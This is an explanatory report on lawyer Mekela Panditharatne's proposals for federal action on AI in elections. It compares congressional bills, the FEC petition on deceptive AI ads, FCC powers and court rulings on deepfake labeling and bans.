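# Mekela Panditharatne on federal action on AI in elections: Congress, the FEC and the FCC

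## Who Panditharatne is and why she wants federal rules

Mekela Panditharatne is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. Since 2023 she has argued that the United States needs rules for artificial intelligence in elections. Much of her argument concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, usually made with AI, that show people saying or doing things they did not, or events that did not happen. She also wants states to act, but many of her proposals depend on Congress, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

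As of late 2025, the Brennan Center listed Panditharatne as counsel in its Elections and Government Program. She previously worked at Earthjustice, an environmental law group, where she represented Native American tribes challenging the Army Corps of Engineers' approval of the Line 3 pipeline, and the NAACP in a suit for stronger federal standards on lead in water. She also led a civil rights case that won Spanish-speaking and other immigrant communities in Texas a right to take part in environmental decisions. Before Earthjustice, she worked on post-disaster governance in Puerto Rico as a fellow at the Natural Resources Defense Council. She has a law degree from Yale.

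Panditharatne makes most of her argument in three texts. She wrote the Brennan Center's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (June 2023) with Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, and its *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (April 2024) alone. The longest of the three, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (February 2025), is a report by five authors, with Panditharatne listed first and Norden second. She also wrote a shorter essay with Douglas Kriner and Daniel Weiner on how AI could mimic the letters and comments that citizens send to government. The Brennan Center's *Technology and Elections Experts on AI's Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* announced the essay in November 2023.

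Panditharatne's colleagues Weiner and Lawrence Norden wrote the Center's paper on regulating deepfakes without her, according to Aspen Digital's reading list, and other colleagues signed Center filings with the agencies. Those documents give the Center's position but are not her own work.

### What the three federal bodies can do

Congress has the widest reach. It writes the statutes that the FEC and the FCC apply, and it could impose a single duty on campaigns, broadcasters, online platforms and AI developers, or ban a particular kind of fake nationwide. The First Amendment limits such laws, and courts strongly protect political speech.

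The FEC enforces federal campaign finance law. Its regulations govern the "paid for by" notices on political ads, and it polices fraudulent misrepresentation. That offense covers falsely speaking or acting for another candidate or party in a damaging way, or falsely claiming to raise money for one. The FEC can interpret the offense but has no power to create a new one. Government Technology reported that in 2023 petitioners asked it to confirm that the existing rule covers deceptive AI.

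The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television, cable and satellite services. Its powers are strongest over calls. After a ruling in February 2024, it could fine companies that use AI voices in unlawful robocalls or block the carriers that transmit them, according to Fortune (2024). The rules it was planning that summer for broadcast advertising were more limited. They concerned disclosure and would not have prohibited AI content, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted. Social media posts are largely outside the FCC's authority.

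States run American elections, and some people want them to act before Congress does. *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, a set of recommendations written before the 2024 vote, took this position, citing New York Assemblymember Alex Bores on the states' constitutional authority and judging that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Panditharatne does not really disagree. The 2025 report addresses nearly every proposal to both state and federal lawmakers, and describes it as uncertain whether Congress or the Trump administration would make AI regulation a priority. She wants federal rules because much of the harm she expects travels across state lines by phone and internet.

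### The harms she describes

In their 2023 essay, Panditharatne and Giansiracusa emphasized cost. In 2016, Russian state-affiliated organizations employed hundreds of people and had more than a million dollars a month to spend on influencing the US presidential election. They argued that a similar or much larger campaign would now need a fraction of the staff and less money, and would be harder to detect. Mistranslations and misused idioms exposed earlier Russian efforts, but a language model can correct such errors.

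They argue that elections are an easy subject for such tools because the same false stories about rigged machines and discarded mail ballots return every cycle, so the text language models learn from already contains many examples to imitate. Millions of machine-written posts can also make a fringe claim look like common opinion, even if no single post is persuasive.

Her 2024 brief shifts focus from what voters believe to whether they vote. Its leading example was the fake Biden robocall before that year's New Hampshire primary, but the tactic is old. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later. In 2018 and 2020, operatives targeted Latino communities with false claims that immigration officers were patrolling polling places. AI adds convincing voices and pictures. Panditharatne imagined fake depictions of emergencies at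 vote centers, damaged drop boxes, and election workers turning eligible people away, released on or just before Election Day, when officials have little time to respond.

She was cautious about AI's power to persuade. In the brief, she acknowledged that AI will not magically overcome partisanship and motivated reasoning, and she mentioned a study that cast doubt on the microtargeting potential of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. But she argued that "even a small effect multiplied by the millions could become meaningful."

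One danger in the brief is that software can make it easier to challenge voter registrations in bulk. Most states let private citizens challenge another person's registration. In Georgia, a handful of activists challenged close to 100,000 registrations by crudely matching voter rolls against address lists and other incomplete records. Some eligible people, including unhoused voters, had to defend their right to vote at short notice. A program called EagleAI automates the matching and prepares the challenge forms in a few clicks. Labeling videos would not address this problem, which is one reason her proposals go well beyond deepfakes.

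Another problem is the liar's dividend, which means that people can dismiss real evidence more easily because convincing fakes exist. The example in the 2023 Brennan Center essay comes from Gabon, whose president spent several months of 2018 abroad for medical treatment while rumors grew. When the government released a video to prove that he was alive, opponents called it a forgery. The video was probably genuine, but people knew that such forgeries were possible, so the accusation was believable enough to add to the confusion. A labeling law may not solve this problem. It would help only if voters could treat the absence of a label as some evidence that footage is real, which would require nearly everyone to comply.

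### How much harm AI did in 2024

The 2023 essay warned of a new era in elections and told lawmakers that they must not delay, though it qualified most of its predictions with "could." In April 2024, Panditharatne wrote that it remained unclear how much AI would change vote suppression that year. The 2025 report gave a "Yes and no" answer to the question of whether the fears and promises had been overhyped.

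Panditharatne and colleagues wrote that it would be a stretch to say AI had transformed the election, and that the worst-case scenarios did not come to pass. But they also listed ways it had been used. Foreign adversaries built copycat news sites filled with apparently AI-written stories, campaigns put deepfakes of politicians into misleading ads, and activists used AI in voter suppression efforts. They saw these uses as pilots, because most American companies were not expected to adopt AI widely until the second half of the decade and they thought elections would follow a similar path.

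So she lowered her estimate of the damage and moved her forecast of serious trouble to a later date. A critic could fairly object that a forecast is hard to refute if its date keeps moving. But others held similar views. That October, the Atlantic Council (2024) wrote that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared and that most people treated them more like memes than evidence, but it thought smaller races, which get less national press attention, might be less resilient. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, also found no catastrophe and warned against mistaking that for stability.

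*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is much more skeptical. It mainly argues that the predictions failed because persuading large numbers of voters is very difficult with any tool, and that this will remain true. People come to an election with party loyalties and identities formed over years, and they choose whom to trust. Cheap content does not change that, and it has to compete for attention in an already saturated market.

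The essay can draw on solid experiments. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They then ran nine new experiments and found the same average. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. A third team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout, knowledge or candidate favorability. If professional campaigns spend billions to so little effect, large numbers of synthetic posts seem unlikely to do much better.

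This is strong evidence against the fear that AI will talk voters into changing sides, but weaker evidence against the fears in Panditharatne's 2024 brief. A false report that the polling place is on fire can keep voters home without changing their opinion of either candidate, and experiments with ordinary campaign ads do not test that. The eight-month experiment did find small effects on turnout, distinguishable from zero. The essay also cites an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. That finding is reassuring about fakes but less so about the liar's dividend, which depends on people doubting things that are true.

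The Knight essay also argues that attention to AI may distract from more serious threats, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. That is a fair criticism of much commentary from 2023, but it applies less to Panditharatne because a large part of her 2024 brief covers mass registration challenges and wrongful purges.

Elections since then offer some support for her points about scale and turnout. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, analyzed three recent elections in *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) and found that generative AI makes it easier for state-linked actors to produce bilingual, locally tailored content in high volume. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported that misuse of AI in the 2025 elections included attempts to lower turnout. These findings don't show that the content influenced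 voters or that the attempts lowered turnout.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-made advertising became ordinary campaign practice in the November 2026 midterms, much as the 2025 report had expected. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. Ten days later, a tally by the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that monitors political advertising, stood at 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026). After the vote, Deck (2026) put total spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. That implies a 2024 figure of about $60,000, so the multiple mostly shows that such ads barely existed then.

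Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads, by Deck's figures. They often used AI to place an opponent beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

The party's Senate campaign arm made one of the most discussed fakes. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seems to stand smiling before a Texas flag, call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and add, "So true." The case is awkward for any rule because Talarico never filmed the video, but much of the script came from social media posts he had written years before, and the words "AI-generated" appeared on screen.

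These sums record what advertisers paid to promote the ads, not how the ads affected votes. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so a simple comparison of places with and without the ads would be misleading. The $187 million is a little over 1 percent of total spending in the 2024 cycle, which was more than $15 billion according to the Knight essay. The Wesleyan tally also includes any ad made at least partly with AI, whether the software invented a speech or only filled in a background. Counts of paid advertising would miss an anonymous robocall or an unpaid post showing a wrecked ballot box, which are closer to what Panditharatne feared in 2024.

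The figure on disclosure bears more directly on her case for federal rules. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI. A missing notice is not necessarily a violation, because the duty to disclose depends on the state, and Franz and Ridout blame that patchwork of laws for many of the omissions. The omissions don't prove that anyone was fooled, but they do mean that a voter in 2026 could infer almost nothing from a missing label about whether a political video was real.

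## Congress: labels for most manipulated media, bans for some

Panditharatne asked Congress for disclosure rules three years before the 2026 midterms, in which most AI campaign videos carried no notice. In their 2023 Brennan Center essay, she and Giansiracusa supported the Honest Ads Act, a Senate bill that would require "paid for by" notices and other disclosures on many more online ads. They thought Congress could improve the bill by making advertisers disclose AI's role in producing certain political messages, but did not specify which messages or how large the role had to be.

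That November, in *AI Insight Forum*, Norden (2023) gave senators a more exact version, asking for labels on AI-generated images, video and audio that depict candidates or events in substantially misleading ways. Norden also wanted the public file of online political ads that the Honest Ads Act would create to include AI's role where appropriate. The statement was Norden's own, but the 2025 report, which Norden co-wrote, takes much the same approach.

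In the report, Panditharatne and colleagues proposed requiring labels on most manipulated media, which here means any image, audio or video substantially faked or altered by technical means, with or without AI. They would ban only a few kinds of content that are especially harmful to elections.

### What would need a label

Under their test, artificial or substantially modified content needs a label if it would give a reasonable viewer or listener "a significantly different understanding of the speech or events depicted" from what actually occurred. A video altered with ordinary editing software to make a candidate seem to praise a policy she was attacking would need a label, but an ad that uses AI to brighten a photograph would not. They kept the test narrow because they believe that labels on nearly every ad would become meaningless, and they accept that it will miss some harmful content.

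The test is hard to apply to the Talarico video. Viewers saw Talarico make a speech he never gave, which suggests that the ad needed its label. But much of the wording was his own, so the party could argue that viewers got a fair idea of his views. A court would have to decide whether "speech" in the test means the performance or the opinion.

The duty to label would fall on candidates, parties, political action committees (PACs) and others who pay for messages that plainly target voters. It would also cover people they pay to spread such content, but not ordinary people who post about politics unpaid. The authors expect rules on ordinary speakers to face more legal challenges. Anonymous unpaid posts would not be covered, so the authors want large platforms to fill part of that gap by detecting and labeling deceptive election content. Platforms would also have to record synthetic ads in any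 public ad database the law requires them to keep.

The authors suggest a short label that reads "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated." They also want developers to embed watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-made content, and want the law to stop later users from removing them. They note that most existing state laws exempt some news coverage, and think there may be a case for exempting some parody and satire, which they consider less likely to deceive voters.

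A separate rule would require campaigns, parties and PACs to disclose in plain language when they use a chatbot that holds continuous conversations with voters, or an automated account that poses as a human. An automated account that only "likes" the campaign's posts would need a label too. The authors worry that a chatbot will make promises that are not in the candidate's platform. Bayar (2026) raised the same concern after campaigns had begun using such chatbots, in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, a guest article for the Brennan Center.

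In her April 2024 Brennan Center brief, Panditharatne called for a broader rule that would also have covered AI messages targeted at voters using demographic or behavioral data, and messages that campaigns send with little human supervision. The 2025 version covers only interactive programs and accounts that impersonate people.

### Bans on deception about voting

Panditharatne and colleagues concede that labels are "not a panacea," because some viewers won't notice them, editors can remove them, and regulators will struggle to check ads that only small groups see. They therefore want to ban lies about where, when or how to vote.

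They start with the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act. The bill would make it illegal to knowingly spread material falsehoods about the time, place or manner of a federal election in the 60 days before it, with the intent to prevent or deter people from voting. It applies whether or not the speaker used AI. A Senate version first went to committee in 2021. Nine Democrats sponsored the current version, S. 2912, in September 2025. LegiScan's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* lists it as pending in the Judiciary Committee.

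Panditharatne wants two additions, one of which concerns developers who build AI tools to deceive voters. Suppose someone trains a chatbot on false claims about mail voting and offers it as a help line, hoping to keep people from voting. If the chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, a law that requires knowledge of each false claim might not apply, because the developer did not write that answer and may never have seen it.

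In the 2024 Brennan Center brief, she proposed that it should be enough for the developer to know that the tool was designed to produce false claims. Under the 2025 report's proposal, the developer must instead have intended to suppress votes when designing and distributing the product. That protects a company whose general-purpose chatbot mistakenly gives the wrong polling hours, but it could make cases hard to win. Panditharatne had observed in 2024 that some deceptive schemes go unpunished because intent is difficult to prove.

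The 2025 report also proposes a broader rule that would require ordinary developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters and the election process. It recommends that Congress consider clarifying that Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what users post, does not protect companies that develop or deploy generative AI.

The other addition is a ban on fakes that show obstacles to voting. It would apply in the 60 days before an election to anyone who knowingly distributes digitally created or altered media in order to stop or deter people from voting. The media would have to falsely show one of the following:

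- damage to voting machines, ballots or drop boxes, or other problems with them
- an emergency at a polling place, or something blocking access to it
- an election worker preventing someone from voting

Affected voters and voter-assistance groups could sue, and government authorities could also enforce the ban. If election officials did not adequately correct the false information, state and federal attorneys general would have to.

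The authors are more tentative about fakes that cast doubt on the result, such as a video of officials destroying ballots, and ask lawmakers only to "consider" a narrow ban. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite a later case, reported by Los Angeles County's registrar, in which people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud.

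Other bills contain parts of Panditharatne's plan. Senator Jeff Merkley's *FAIR Elections Act* would ban knowingly distributing false AI-generated election content intended to stop someone from voting, and would restrict removals from the voter rolls. The *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act*, listed in the ETO AGORA database, would apply to developers as well as deployers of AI. But because it prohibits using an algorithm to intentionally defraud people of the vote, it might not cover a developer who only builds the tool and supplies it to others.

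### The bill to ban candidate deepfakes

The best-known proposal in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), deals with fakes of candidates. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins introduced it, and Representative Derek Kilmer followed with a House version in April 2024. The Senate Rules Committee advanced the bill along with two others on May 15, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). On July 31, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass it (Congressional Record, 2024), but that Congress ended without enacting it.

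The sponsors tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) (S. 1213). It would prohibit anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video to influence an election or raise money. The ban would cover media that show a federal candidate or form part of a public message that promotes or attacks one. It would apply no matter how far off the election is.

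Like Panditharatne's label test, the definition depends on how a reasonable person would perceive the media. The media must appear authentic, and it must either give that person a "fundamentally different" impression than the original would or make them believe that someone did or said something they did not. The bill covers only media made with machine learning or similarly complex computation, so it might miss a fake made by hand in simple editing software. It also leaves unclear whether "knowingly" means that distributors must know the media is deceptive or only that they are distributing it, although courts often interpret the word in the first, stricter sense.

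Satire and parody are exempt. Broadcasters can show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question, and newspapers and online publications can publish one if they clearly state that it is inaccurate. Adding a label does not exempt campaigns, although a prominent label might persuade a court that the video would not deceive a reasonable person.

The candidate in the fake could sue for damages or ask a court to stop its distribution, a request the court would have to prioritize. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Because the ban would become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, the FEC could presumably enforce it too, but the bill gives the agency no specific role.

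Representative Julie Johnson of Texas introduced the House companion, H.R. 5272, on September 10, 2025. As of April 2026, LegisLetter's *H.R. 5272* recorded no action on the bill after its referral to committee, and PolicySoup's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* still listed S. 1213 as in committee that June. In September, Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* noted that there were no federal rules on AI in elections. There is no sign that either bill has moved since, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

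Panditharatne does not appear to have commented publicly on this Act. It bans fakes of candidates that her proposals would generally allow with a label, but she has not argued that Congress should reject such a ban. In 2024 she wrote that many bills had focused on deepfakes that damage candidates, and that fakes threatening the right to vote deserved "similar attention."

The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which the Rules Committee advanced at the same May 2024 meeting, is closer to Panditharatne's approach. It would direct the FEC to require disclosure when political ads contain substantially AI-generated media, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election*. Klobuchar presented such disclaimers as a complement to the deepfake ban in a statement archived by Vote Smart. But Panditharatne would base the requirement on whether the result misleads. A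 rule based on how much AI an advertiser used could require labels on harmless AI-made scenery and miss a misleading edit made without AI.

### How the rules would treat three videos

Suppose that, three weeks before a Senate election, a PAC pays to run an AI-generated video of a candidate promising to abolish Social Security, which she never did. A comedian posts a clip of her singing about how much she hates voters. On election morning, an anonymous account posts a fake video of a flooded polling place to keep people at home.

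| Video | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act | Panditharatne's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ad | Banned; the candidate could sue | Not covered | Allowed with a label |
| Satirical clip | Exempt | Not covered | No label from an unpaid comedian; a satire exemption might also apply |
| Flooded polling place | Probably not covered, because it neither shows nor mentions a candidate | Covered if it makes a false claim about the time, place or manner of voting; uncertain if it only shows water | Banned; affected voters could sue |

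S. 1213 and Panditharatne's rule differ most clearly on the attack ad. The bill would let the candidate try to get it taken down, though possibly not before many people had voted. Her rule would let the PAC keep running it with a notice that the video had been manipulated, so the false promise would still reach voters.

The flood video shows why she wants another ban. If its caption said voting had moved to Thursday, the Deceptive Practices Act would clearly apply. But if the video had no caption, the poster could argue that it made no claim about voting rules. Her ban would remove that argument by explicitly covering emergencies at polling places, but a prosecutor would still have to identify the anonymous poster and prove intent.

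### Free speech

In testimony to the Senate Rules Committee, First Amendment lawyer Ari Cohn argued broadly against new restrictions. Cohn said that new media have always caused political alarm. Secular and religious authorities responded to the printing press with repression, and fears about money in politics later led to attempts to regulate even personal political blogs. Cohn thinks AI promises to enhance political speech.

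Panditharatne and colleagues acknowledge that AI can be useful to political speakers such as Imran Khan, the Pakistani opposition leader, who used an AI-generated video to address supporters from prison. They therefore favor narrow regulation and prefer labels, which leave the message in circulation. They argue that First Amendment precedents give lawmakers much more room to require labels than to ban speech, and note that courts have upheld many campaign finance disclosure rules because transparency does not "prevent anyone from speaking."

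Gardner and Cleland object to laws that define a technology and then ban it. They argue that a narrow definition lets people avoid the ban by switching tools, while a broad one can cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. This objection applies more strongly to S. 1213, which depends on a definition of AI, than to Panditharatne's label test or her ban on fakes about voting, because both of hers also cover other editing methods.

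Court rulings are a more serious problem for her. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged a California law that let people who received materially deceptive election content sue for damages. The dispute involved a deepfake, which many people considered satire, of Kamala Harris disparaging her own candidacy. Federal judge John Mendez had temporarily blocked the law by the time the 2025 report appeared. Panditharatne and colleagues called the law unduly broad and suggested that an exemption for satire might have been appropriate.

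Mendez struck it down in August 2025. He held in the U.S. District Court's *Kohls v. Bonta* that the law discriminated based on content and therefore had to survive strict scrutiny. Under that standard, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that election integrity is a compelling interest but found that California had less restrictive options. He also objected to the labels satirists had to use, writing that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

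He also struck down a companion law on online platforms, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. The court does not appear to have ruled.

Two other states have since lost in court. The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that a judge had rejected Hawaii's ban on deceptive AI election content, even though the law allowed such content with a prominent disclaimer. Violators faced fines and possible jail time. Montana's deepfake law required disclaimers on negative AI ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September a judge blocked the state from enforcing it against a political committee that had added pride flags and preferred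 pronouns to photos of candidates. The court found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

So a label requirement does not guarantee that a law will survive in court. Panditharatne's version avoids some of the features that hurt these states' laws by focusing on paid political messages and treating flattering fakes the same as hostile ones. But it still depends on whether content is misleading, so a judge could apply strict scrutiny. S. 1213 would probably have more trouble because it bans political speech outright.

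These are trial court decisions, and appeals courts may disagree. Minnesota's deepfake ban remains in force, but that is little evidence that such bans are constitutional. The Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it in February 2026 because a state lawmaker had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

Panditharatne's proposed ban on fakes about voting has a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. In 2024 she wrote that such fakes would likely receive less constitutional protection than fakes about candidates. A false video of a flood, posted to keep people from voting, adds little to political debate, and the ban's intent requirement would protect someone who shared it in good faith.

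### Do labels work?

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, McIsaac (2024) preferred alternatives to new bans and disclosure rules, such as public awareness and individual responsibility. Panditharatne and colleagues also want voter education, but in addition to labels. They estimate that a national campaign about AI risks would cost $126 million. Courts, however, may treat education as a substitute for labels. In the Hawaii case, the judge faulted the state for not showing that better digital and political literacy would be insufficient.

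Labels also have practical problems. For Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working*, researchers had to search Meta's and Google's political ad archives by hand for a small gray line that read "digitally created," because the exported data did not include the labels. If people looking for the notices have to work that hard, many voters will probably scroll past them. Panditharatne's call for clearly visible labels and searchable ad records would address both problems, but voters who notice a warning may still believe the ad.

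Hidden watermarks avoid the problem of small print, but they help only if software checks for them. The 2025 report cites the California AI Transparency Act as the first law to require them. In October 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for the digital labels the law requires. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a campaign image is real may therefore get the wrong answer even when the image carries the required mark.

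## The FEC: the petition on deceptive AI in campaign ads

Panditharatne asked much less of the FEC than of Congress. In their June 2023 Brennan Center essay, she and Giansiracusa wanted the agency's ad disclosure rules to cover every kind of online message it could regulate under existing law. They mentioned posts by paid influencers and content that someone pays to promote, because campaigns could use either to spread AI-made material.

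### The gap in the rules for online ads

The FEC had only recently updated its rules for online ads. Its *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022), which took effect in March 2023, required "paid for by" notices only on messages that someone had paid to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. It was unclear whether a video needed a notice if a campaign posted it for free and then paid the platform to show it to more people.

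The FEC was already considering a fix. In *Technological Modernization* (2022), a notice from that December, it asked the public whether the rules should also cover messages "promoted for a fee." Some organizations worried that the phrase would cover what they paid staff to write and post messages.

The FEC's final rule, *Technological Modernization* (2024), took effect in March 2024. It added the phrase but defined it narrowly. According to the law firm Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025), a payment counts only if it goes to a website or platform to boost content. An influencer's video may therefore need a notice if a campaign pays a platform to show it to more users, but the new wording does not apply if the campaign pays the influencer to post it.

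The FEC has addressed paid promotion but not paid influencers. The Campaign Legal Center, an election law group, asked the FEC to address influencers too in its October 2025 *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications*. *Who's Accountable for AI Usage in Digital Campaign Ads*, from Harvard's Ash Center, describes campaigns paying influencers precisely to get around the rules for paid ads.

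Even with a complete fix, viewers would not learn that a video was fake, because a "paid for by" notice only identifies the ad's buyer. A campaign can put an accurate notice on a fabricated video of a speech.

### Public Citizen's petition

In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen filed a rulemaking petition, a formal request that an agency write or amend a regulation. It asked the FEC to apply the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deceptive AI content in campaign ads. Panditharatne's essay, published the next month, does not mention the petition.

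Congress passed the ban in 1974 in response to Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign. Nixon's operatives had run fake ads in which Edmund Muskie, a Democratic rival, seemed to support the Cuban government, according to a comment to the FEC by Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023).

The law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, has two parts. Paragraph (a) bars only federal candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently passing themselves or their committees off as speaking, writing or "otherwise acting for or on behalf of" a different candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. Paragraph (b) applies to everyone, but it only bars people from falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. In 2002 the FEC explained that a communication is "damaging" if the sender intends it to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate or party.

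Much of the dispute over the petition was about the meaning of the word "for." In an example from Public Citizen, candidate Jones posts a deepfake of candidate Smith insisting that the sun revolves around the earth. Public Citizen argues that Jones has put words in Smith's mouth and has therefore spoken "for" Smith. Opponents reply that Jones has lied about Smith but has not pretended to be Smith's campaign, especially if Jones's name is on the post.

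On June 22, 2023, the commissioners split 3-3 on whether to invite public comment, and the tie stopped the petition. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* reported the debate. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, said the FEC could police only fraudulent fundraising and cases in which one candidate's agent poses as another's. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, also doubted that the agency had jurisdiction, but voted to take comments because they might help the FEC or Congress. Some commissioners complained that Public Citizen had not cited the regulation it wanted amended.

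Public Citizen tried again on July 13 with its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation”* (2023). This time it cited the regulation, 11 CFR 110.16(a), and proposed amending it so that the ban would expressly apply when candidates or their agents misrepresent a rival through deliberately false AI-generated content. They could avoid the penalties by including a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. Public Citizen also said the ban would not cover parody, because parody does not try to deceive anyone.

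For candidates' own ads, the result would have been close to the labeling rule Panditharatne later proposed to Congress. But her rule would cover more advertisers and more kinds of fakes.

In August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments, and they received more than 2,000. The Brennan Center filed one on October 16, 2023. In its summary, the Center argued that existing law let the FEC act against candidates who impersonate their rivals and against fake fundraising appeals by third parties (Brennan Center, 2023). It conceded that comprehensive regulation would probably require action by Congress. The summary lists no signatory, so the comment is the Center's position, not necessarily Panditharatne's.

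Others cited Panditharatne's 2023 essay in comments to the FEC. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic cited it for its account of a fake video of President Biden bringing back the military draft. Common Cause and the Leadership Conference (2023) also cited the essay. Neither citation means that she endorsed the petition.

### The case against a rule

Opponents of the petition only had to show that Congress had never given the FEC power over deepfakes. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the agency in 2024, made that argument at length. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he pointed out that the FEC can write only the rules it needs to carry out its statute. He read paragraph (a) as a ban on posing as a rival's campaign, not on lying about the rival.

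Past cases support that reading. In 2000 the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, mailed voters a letter criticizing the Democratic candidate. The letter carried the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats, and the only sign of the real sender was tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 the agency saw no violation in a satirical mailer from the House Republicans' campaign committee. The mailer attributed invented statements to a candidate but identified its real source.

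Cooksey thought a deepfake in a candidate's own ad was closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. He also cited bills that would give the FEC authority over deceptive AI as evidence that it had none. That inference is weak, because Congress may also pass a law to settle a doubt or cover more people. The earlier cases are harder to dismiss, and Lindenbaum's doubts show the objection was not simply partisan.

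The practical arguments have held up less well. By September 2024 the FEC had considered no enforcement case or advisory opinion involving AI. Cooksey concluded that the agency lacked the expertise and evidence to write a sensible rule and should wait for real cases instead of regulating against "merely hypothetical dangers." After the 2026 midterms, a lack of examples is no longer a reason to wait.

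Cooksey added that doctored images were not new, citing a composite photograph that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated in 1950, which showed Senator Millard Tydings talking to a former leader of the American Communist Party. The example is not very reassuring, since Tydings lost his seat, though nobody knows how many votes the picture changed. On free speech, Cooksey expected judges to apply strict scrutiny, as they have since done with state deepfake laws.

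The Institute for Free Speech (2024) objected to the word "damaging," which it considered too vague to apply to deepfakes. It cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire as one example. Biden had opposed the timing of that primary and was not on the ballot, so the Institute asked how the FEC could decide whether a call telling people not to vote in it had damaged him. The FEC's 2002 explanation answers this fairly well. Biden was a write-in candidate, and a call that kept his supporters at home would have reduced his vote count.

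The Institute's point about parody is stronger. The musician Kid Rock distributed what looked like material for a US Senate campaign, then described it as a parody to promote concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the resulting complaint, but another commissioner and the agency's own lawyers took the material at face value. If the FEC could not agree on that case, it would struggle to judge whether a deadpan deepfake was parody.

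Public Citizen (2023) had answered several of these objections in a comment the previous October. It distinguished misstating an opponent's views from faking the opponent's voice. A candidate whose position is misdescribed can correct the record, but one whose voice is convincingly faked can only deny the recording, and voters have to weigh that denial against what they think they heard. Public Citizen argued that faking an opponent's voice is fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

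It also argued that a notice naming Jones does not solve the problem, because viewers would still believe they were watching Smith. To support this, Public Citizen used a test from Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, who looked for a false identity, the lack of an adequate disclaimer, a believable message and an intent to deceive. Public Citizen thought deceptive deepfakes met all four conditions. But Goodman wrote the test for fraudulent fundraising, and he treated an accurate notice of who paid as a strong reason to find no misrepresentation.

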